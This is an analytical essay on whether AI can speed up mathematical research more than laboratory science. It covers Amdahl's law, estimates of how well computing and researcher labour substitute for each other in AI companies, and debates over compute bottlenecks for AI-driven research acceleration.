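Intrinsic complexity also limits mathematics differently from experimental research. Amodei's example is the three-body problem, predicting how three objects move under each other's gravity. Small errors in the measured starting positions grow until the prediction is useless, and more intelligence barely helps. In a purely mathematical version, the starting positions are exact, so a computer that keeps enough digits can calculate the motion arbitrarily far ahead, and the only obstacle is the length of the calculation.

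Physical laws limit computation in mathematics as in any other field, but they can make one method impossible while another still answers the question. In the Pythagorean triples problem, there are 2⁷⁸²⁵ ways to divide the numbers up to 7,825 into two groups. Erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, so a computer that erased just one bit for each division would need far more energy than the observable universe contains. Heule and his colleagues solved the problem with about two days of computing because their solver ruled out enormous numbers of divisions at once.

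Amodei expects most of these limits to weaken over time. For example, an AI might invent a way to use cells in a dish for experiments that now require live animals. A reader commenting in *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* goes further and asks how anyone could be confident that there is no way to speed up or avoid most of the bottlenecks. In biology, though, the new method usually still includes an experiment, while a mathematician can sometimes replace a calculation entirely with an argument.

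### The case that mathematics escapes

In *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, Blekhman applies Amdahl's reasoning to laboratory science. If reading the literature and forming hypotheses take 5 percent of a project, making them 100 times as fast shortens the project by less than 5 percent. In the 100-day mathematics project, only 5 percent of the work stays slow. The same 100-fold speedup in thinking makes the laboratory project about 1.05 times as fast and the mathematics project 16.8 times as fast.

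Jones similarly contrasts pure mathematics, where superintelligence could bring enormous gains, with drug development and particle physics, where it might speed up progress only modestly.

*How AI is reshaping discovery in maths and physics* (Burtsev, He and colleagues, 2026), a comment article in *Nature*, gives a further reason for optimism. It describes experiments in mathematics and theoretical physics as "cheap, fast and digital", whereas biologists and chemists have to mix reagents, culture cells and deal with noisy data.

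Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) reports that José Penadés and his team at Imperial College London spent most of a decade working out how a family of superbugs spreads antibiotic resistance. When Penadés described the problem to an AI agent called Co-Scientist, it returned five possible explanations in two days and ranked the team's unpublished one first. Having the idea at the start would have saved the team years, but they would still have had to test it in the laboratory. A mathematician given a complete formal proof could have checked it by computer, without any laboratory work.

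But some digital experiments need a lot of computing time. The Schubert calculus experiment ran for 19 months on the computers available, and factoring RSA-896 took about 30 GPU-years. The known search for a projective plane of order 12 would take too long on any computer. These are exceptions, and Burtsev and colleagues are right that the small tests mathematicians run every day are fast and need little computation. The average experiment could need little computation even if a few important ones were impossible to run.

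Quick experiments may also depend on earlier, slower ones. Burtsev and colleagues mention researchers who used AI in 2022 to analyse large data sets of elliptic curves, a type of equation that number theorists study. They found wave-like bands that reminded them of flocks of starlings. Their search was practical partly because other mathematicians had already spent years computing tables of these curves.

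Matt von Hippel, a science writer and former physicist, challenged AI companies to calculate a nine-loop amplitude in a simplified theory of particles, which he expected to require a lot of computation. An amplitude gives the probability of a particle collision, and each extra loop makes the answer more precise but usually makes the calculation much longer. Von Hippel explains in *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops* (2026) that computation seemed a more dependable obstacle than the need for a new idea, because nobody knows how hard an idea is to find until someone finds it. Claude met the challenge about a month later.

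This example shows that an expert can overestimate a computational obstacle, but it is only one problem from theoretical physics, so it doesn't show that AI can overcome most such obstacles. The speed could have come from a better method, better code or more computing power, and only a better method would mean that the problem required less calculation than physicists thought.

Jones's claim that AI could speed up mathematics enormously also depends on how small a share of the work is calculation. With θ = −1 and a budget that can be moved to calculation, his formula limits the speedup to a factor of 10,000 for a field that is 1 percent calculation and a factor of 4 for one that is half calculation.

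Jones has some evidence that strong bottlenecks are common. In a 2019 study of hundreds of scientific and technological fields, he and Mohammad Ahmadpoor estimated a negative θ in every field, with a median of about −1, the value in Amdahl's law. But they compared the contributions of different people, not of people and machines. The study is therefore better evidence about whether a strong mathematician can make up for a weak coauthor than about whether thinking can replace a computer search.

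### The bottleneck in laboratory science

Scientists already report that thinking has become faster and other steps now limit their research. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists for *AI in Science*, who estimated that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. In a 40-hour week, that would make the same work about 1.2 times faster. The scientists put most of the saved time back into research.

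Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that about 44 percent of respondents said their main bottleneck had moved in the past two years to later stages, such as experiments and data collection. About 41 percent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25 percent said theirs had shrunk. We would expect this if AI sped up producing ideas more than testing them.

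The figures are only a rough measure of a bottleneck. The team recruited the scientists through online panels, which may have attracted frequent users of AI, and relied on the scientists' own estimates of the time saved. A backlog can also grow because AI makes it easy to write down weak hypotheses that nobody needs to test. Still, such a large share of the scientists reported the same shift that at least some laboratories are probably not keeping up.

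Among those who saved time, 89 percent spent more than a tenth of it checking what the AI produced, and 46 percent spent more than a quarter. Codreanu told Hall that checking affects fields differently. A computer can check a mathematical proof against formal rules, but someone has to make a protein and test it in a living system to check its predicted function.

Speeding up experiments often takes engineering outside the AI. Blekhman describes a startup, Capable, which says its laboratory can go from AI-led drug design to experimental data in 24 hours. Only one of the six parts of its platform designs the drugs, while others make them, check their quality and test them in cells and mice. Google DeepMind points out that even automated laboratories have to wait for cells to grow and reactions to finish.

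A field that needs little laboratory work may still have a limit on how much AI can speed it up. Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026), which Jones co-led, includes scenarios for different fields. *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), a summary in Korean, gives the results for statistics and computer science. In these fields, research output about doubles with AI's current abilities and increases at most 15- to 16-fold if AI automates every step that isn't physical. Anthropic presents these as scenarios that depend on its assumptions, and we can't infer from them calculation's share of mathematical research.

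### AI research as the closest measured case

AI research is closer to mathematics than biology is, because its experiments are computations. A researcher thinks of a better way to train a model, then trains one to test the idea. AI companies have also spent enough on researchers and chips for economists to study how they divide their spending between the two.

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu did this in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for years between 2014 and 2024. Their main estimates use 27 observations, each covering one company in one year.

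They assumed that a company does its research as cheaply as it can. When wages rise relative to the price of computing, it will use more computing per employee, and the size of this shift reveals the elasticity of substitution, σ:

ln(K/H) = constant + σ × ln(w/r)

K is the computing used for research, H is the number of employees, w is the wage, r is the price of computing, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between computing and employees. If wages double relative to the price of computing, the company uses twice as much computing per employee when σ is 1, and six times as much per employee when σ is 2.58.

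Whitfill and Wu estimated σ, the elasticity of substitution between computing and thinking, at 2.58. At that value the two would be strong substitutes, and thinking alone could in principle speed up research without limit.

Counting near-frontier experiments (those almost as large as the training of a company's main models) instead of raw computing lowered the estimate of σ to −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the company can also run more of these experiments.

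The same spending can support both results because the price of computing fell while the price of a frontier experiment rose. If chips become ten times cheaper per operation but a frontier experiment needs 1,000 times as many operations, the experiment costs 100 times as much. Companies that put a growing share of their money into computing then appear to be switching to something cheaper if price is measured per operation, but if it is measured per experiment, they are spending more on something that has become more expensive, presumably because they can't replace it.

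Whitfill and Wu repeated the analysis with different data:

| Data | Observations | σ, counting computing | σ, counting frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| All data | 27 | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 onwards | 16 | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 23 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 11 | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Computing prices calculated differently | 27 | 0.89 | −0.13 |

The paper describes the results as similar in all cases, but the estimate of 0.89 is an important exception, because 1 is the threshold below which σ implies a ceiling. The estimate's standard error is 0.10, so the true value could be on either side of 1. The estimate of strong substitution therefore depends partly on how the price of computing was calculated.

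A more serious weakness of the estimate near zero is that Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing. OpenAI reportedly spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024, and they applied this ratio to every company and year. This in effect assumes that the number of frontier experiments never changed. They acknowledge that the estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio did change.

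A constant number of frontier experiments also fits poorly with a σ of zero, which would make more staff useless without more experiments. A company in that position would have had no reason to hire. Yet Tadepalli cites an estimate that OpenAI's staff grew about 2.3-fold per year after the release of ChatGPT. Some of the new staff worked on products, but the growth makes it hard to believe that additional researchers had no value.

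### Epoch's argument and Davidson's replies

The research organisation Epoch AI argued that a shortage of computing could soon stop AI from accelerating its own development. It had no good estimate of σ for AI research, so as an example it used Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval's estimate of 0.7 between labour and capital in American manufacturing. Epoch argued that a σ of 0.7 would end the acceleration before AI software became ten times more efficient.

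Davidson reconstructs the argument in his Forethought note with the CES function. A σ of 0.7 corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4. If thinking and computing start with equal weights, progress can then speed up by a factor of at most about six, no matter how many AI researchers there are or how quickly they think. New ideas also become harder to find, so even that pace would eventually slow.

Davidson objects that factory data come from much smaller changes in the ratio of labour to capital than AI could bring. The data also show the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster at thinking, which might matter more in research. He cites a survey by Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, who asked eight AI researchers what would happen if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one instead of its median one. The median guess was that progress would be six times faster.

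Eight guesses are weak evidence, but they suggest that better researchers may be able to work around a shortage of computing by choosing better experiments, running smaller ones and stopping failures early. Davidson argues that manufacturing data may exaggerate the bottleneck in AI research, because a washing machine factory has no clear equivalent of running a smaller experiment.

Davidson also answers the claim that only near-frontier experiments matter. Over the past ten years, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI computing, so the world could run fewer and fewer experiments near that size. If those experiments were essential, progress in algorithms should have slowed. He concludes that researchers must be able to learn from smaller experiments. This is a good argument against a strict bottleneck, but the companies also hired many more researchers, which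 may have hidden a weaker one.

The table compares the estimates, assuming that thinking and computing start with equal weights:

| Estimate | σ | Speedup if thinking is 100 times faster | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whitfill and Wu, counting frontier experiments | About 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Epoch's example from manufacturing | 0.7 | 3.9 | 6 |
| Davidson, lower end (ρ = −0.2) | 0.83 | 6 | 32 |
| Davidson, upper end (ρ = 0) | 1 | 10 | None |
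| Whitfill and Wu, counting computing | 2.58 | 35 | None |

Epoch and Davidson disagree less than you would expect from their arguments. For thinking that is 100 times faster, their estimates differ by a factor of 1.5 to 2.6, while Whitfill and Wu's two estimates differ by a factor of 35. Davidson isn't sure that he disagrees with Epoch's conclusion. He gives a 10 to 40 percent chance that, within a year, better software alone will have the same effect as using 100,000 times as much training compute.

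### Amdahl's law and AI 2027

Lifland and Kokotajlo also co-wrote *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and become superintelligent by the end of 2027. An obvious objection, based on Amdahl's law, is that writing code is only part of AI research, so even infinitely fast programmers would have to wait for their experiments.

The scenario allows for this. At one stage, a company has AI labour equal to 50,000 copies of the best human programmer, each working 30 times as fast, but its algorithms improve only four times as fast as before. In Amdahl's formula, a ceiling of 4 would mean that a quarter of the original work can't speed up. The scenario forecasts larger gains later, when AIs also become better than people at deciding which experiments to run.

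Amdahl's law therefore doesn't refute the forecast, but it shows that the forecast depends most on the assumption that good judgement can greatly reduce the computing needed for each discovery. Such a reduction would raise the maximum speedup. If every discovery still needs a large training run, progress stays close to the pace of the chips. The survey of eight researchers supports the assumption, but they were guessing about the best human colleagues, and the scenario depends on AIs far better than those colleagues.

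Tadepalli's model leaves out the bottleneck of computing for experiments. Even so, AI progress accelerates on its own in only 49 percent of his simulations. In most of the others, the cost of running AIs doesn't fall fast enough.

His baseline σ of 0.61 measures how well one research task can replace another, so it can't settle the argument about experiments. Learning its exact value would remove only about 2 percent of the uncertainty over whether progress accelerates, compared with 45 percent for the rate at which AI becomes more efficient. So in mathematics, N won't necessarily keep rising, and an AI mathematician might stop getting faster long before calculation becomes the bottleneck.

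### What carries over to mathematics

Estimates of σ from AI companies and factories should not be used for mathematics, because they reflect what companies buy when prices change, and even within AI research they range from no substitution to strong substitution. A more basic difference is that mathematicians and AI researchers need computations for different purposes.

AI researchers run experiments to measure how well a model performs when trained in a certain way, because no existing theory reliably predicts this. They may be able to use a smaller model or a more informative test, but they have to train something. When mathematicians use a calculation to prove a theorem, they want to know whether a statement is true, and a different proof may establish that without any calculation, as happened with the Catalan conjecture. Thinking can therefore replace calculation more completely in mathematics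 than in AI research.

This advantage disappears when mathematicians want the output itself, such as the factors of a particular number. Exploration is in between, because a mathematician may need data to find the right conjecture but can discard the data after proving it.

Davidson's suggestions for making better use of experiments apply to mathematical exploration. The Schubert calculus team thought that a month of data would have been strong evidence, so an AI could have stopped the experiment early or chosen more informative cases. Neither approach works for a proof by cases, because the theorem is still unproved when a program has checked 99 percent of the cases and found no counterexample.

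Mathematicians can also make their programs faster, as AI systems already do for computational experiments in biology. Anthropic's *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026) reports that Claude optimised more than 30 models for predicting and designing biological molecules in just under four weeks, making them about four times faster on average. A similar improvement would cut the five days of calculation in the 100-day project to 1.25. If thinking were 100 times faster, this would raise the project's overall speedup from 16.8 to about 45, ignoring the time spent on optimisation. Biologists would still have to test the molecules in a laboratory.

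The disagreement between Whitfill and Wu's two estimates applies to mathematics better than either number does. It shows how much the result depends on whether we count computing or completed experiments. Suppose computing becomes ten times cheaper, but each new case of a mathematical problem needs 1,000 times as much of it as the last. The cost per case then rises 100-fold, just as the cost of frontier experiments rose. A mathematician who insists on settling the next case will find computing scarcer every time, even as chips get cheaper.

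Most mathematicians can avoid a long calculation by looking for a proof that covers all the cases or by studying a different problem, while an AI company that wants a better model eventually has to train it. Calculation should therefore limit mathematics as a whole less than experiments limit AI research, though it may still hold back someone who needs to know whether a projective plane of order 12 exists.

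Mathematics may also build up a backlog of untested ideas if AI produces conjectures faster than computers can test them. Finished proofs are more likely to be held up by a shortage of people to read them. Thang Luong, who led the development of the AI mathematician Aletheia at Google DeepMind, expects "proof indigestion", in which AI produces breakthroughs faster than people can review them. He wants automatic checking to become standard, with systems that can follow both ordinary mathematical writing and Lean.
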